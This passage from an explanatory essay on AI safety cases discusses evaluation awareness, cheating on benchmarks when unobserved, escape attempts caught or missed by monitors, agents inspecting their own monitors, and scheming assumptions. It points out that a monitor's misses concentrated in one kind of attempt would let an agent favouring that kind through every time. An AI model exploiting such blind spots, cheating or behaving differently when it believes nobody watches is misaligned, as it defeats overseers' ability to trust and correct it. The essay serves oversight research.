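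OpenAI found a gap in the other direction when its researchers compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, its coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. A model's belief about the purpose of the test seemed to matter. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but 23% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

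A safety case therefore can't take for granted whether test results make the model look safer than it is. Field data can settle this for common behaviour, as OpenAI's comparison partly did, but not for behaviour that a model would show only when it believed nobody was watching. The effect is also present in real use, where the six models' outputs described the situation as a test in 5% to 23% of cases.

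Developers also publish too little for outsiders to judge how much awareness of being tested matters. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card hardly estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

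### Substitutes for field data

The monitor's reliability is the easiest of the six assumptions to test, because a team can plant problems and count how many the monitor catches. Suppose the team stages 200 escape attempts and the monitor catches 180. If the agents were making five attempts a month, the chance of missing all five would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so a month with no detections would be strong evidence that they weren't trying. If the monitor had caught only 20 of the 200, it would miss all five attempts 59% of the time, and a month with no detections would be only weak evidence.

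The 20 misses deserve more attention than the 90% success rate. The calculation holds if they are scattered at random, but if they are all one kind of attempt that the monitor never catches, an agent that favours this kind will get through every time. Staged attempts also resemble problems the team has already thought of, so the catch rate for unforeseen problems is probably lower.

Controlled tests suit claims about what would have happened without the model. A developer can give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. A developer can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as in the Fable experiment, to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on the hint.

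The developer has to repeat these tests whenever the model or its tools change, and the tests become less reliable over time. OpenAI warns that an environment which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that a stealthy enough model will defeat the tests designed to detect stealth. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes two more limits from the same OpenAI publication. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and auditing agents that search for failures don't show how often those failures occur in real use. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests and auditing agents with observation of real use.

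Another substitute is a proxy one step earlier in the argument. A company could count how often agents look up who reviews their work or read the configuration of their own monitors. These actions would come before any sabotage, though agents would sometimes take them for innocent reasons, such as fixing a bug.

The proxy adds the assumption that harm requires the earlier step. DeepMind's case uses stealth as a proxy, and the reviewers challenged the link between stealth and harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update had privileged access and was poorly checked, and the damage required no stealth. A mistake by an AI system with the same access could do similar damage.

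An expiry date limits how long a false assumption can go unnoticed, but the choice of date needs a justification. Suppose a model scores 20% of the level that the developer considers dangerous, and scores have been doubling every four months. At that rate, new models would reach the dangerous level in a little over nine months. A case that expires after four months would end when scores are around 40%, which leaves time to prepare a new one. The date gives no protection against an assumption that was false from the start, or against a sudden jump in scores. Barrett and colleagues therefore also want the case to list events that trigger a new assessment, such as a model update or wider use.

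Developers can also leave a wider margin. If Fable 5.2 cheats five times as often when nobody mentions a benchmark, developers that can tolerate cheating in 10% of tasks should accept no more than 2% in tests that the model recognises. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 gives a limit of about 9%. The margin that suited Fable 5.1 would have been much too small for Fable 5.2, so developers have to measure again for each release.

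A second, independent support also provides a margin. DeepMind's argument holds if Gemini lacks either of the two abilities, but Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring that it lack both.

### Whether to accept such a case

Barrett and colleagues would not accept a case with unanswered defeaters as grounds for releasing a system that could do severe harm, unless the developer had assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each remaining doubt. DeepMind neither quantified its remaining doubts nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers add that engineers in safety-critical industries typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for severe harm. No known method can show probabilities that low just by testing a system from the outside.

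Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on tests of a finished model. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used to rubber-stamp a decision. Assumptions that no observation can contradict make this easier, because nobody has to reopen the case.

The counterargument is that every safety case takes something for granted. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a system or rule out an undiscovered capability, so a strict rule would block almost every general-purpose model, including harmless ones. An assumption that can't be checked in the field may still have good support from design evidence or controlled tests. DeepMind published its assumptions and known defeaters and claimed validity only for the near future. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit, and they could find its weak points only because DeepMind had published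 it. If outsiders rejected every case with an open doubt, developers would have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely an assumption is to be false, which field data can barely change. Suppose two experts agree that, if an assumption is false, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. One expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, which implies an average of 0.5 deaths a year. The other thinks the chance is 50%, which implies an average of five. A year without a disaster will leave both views almost unchanged, because there was a 99.9% chance of such a year even if the assumption was false.

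The choice is easier when a second protection would still work if the assumption failed. If a developer assumes that its agents don't scheme, but also keeps them on a network they can't leave, safety depends mostly on the network, which staged escape attempts can test. Where there is no second protection and the possible harm is severe, the reviewers have the better argument, because nothing would warn the developer before the harm occurred. For smaller, reversible harms, it seems reasonable to accept the assumption for a few months if the safety case states it openly and names the person who accepted the risk.
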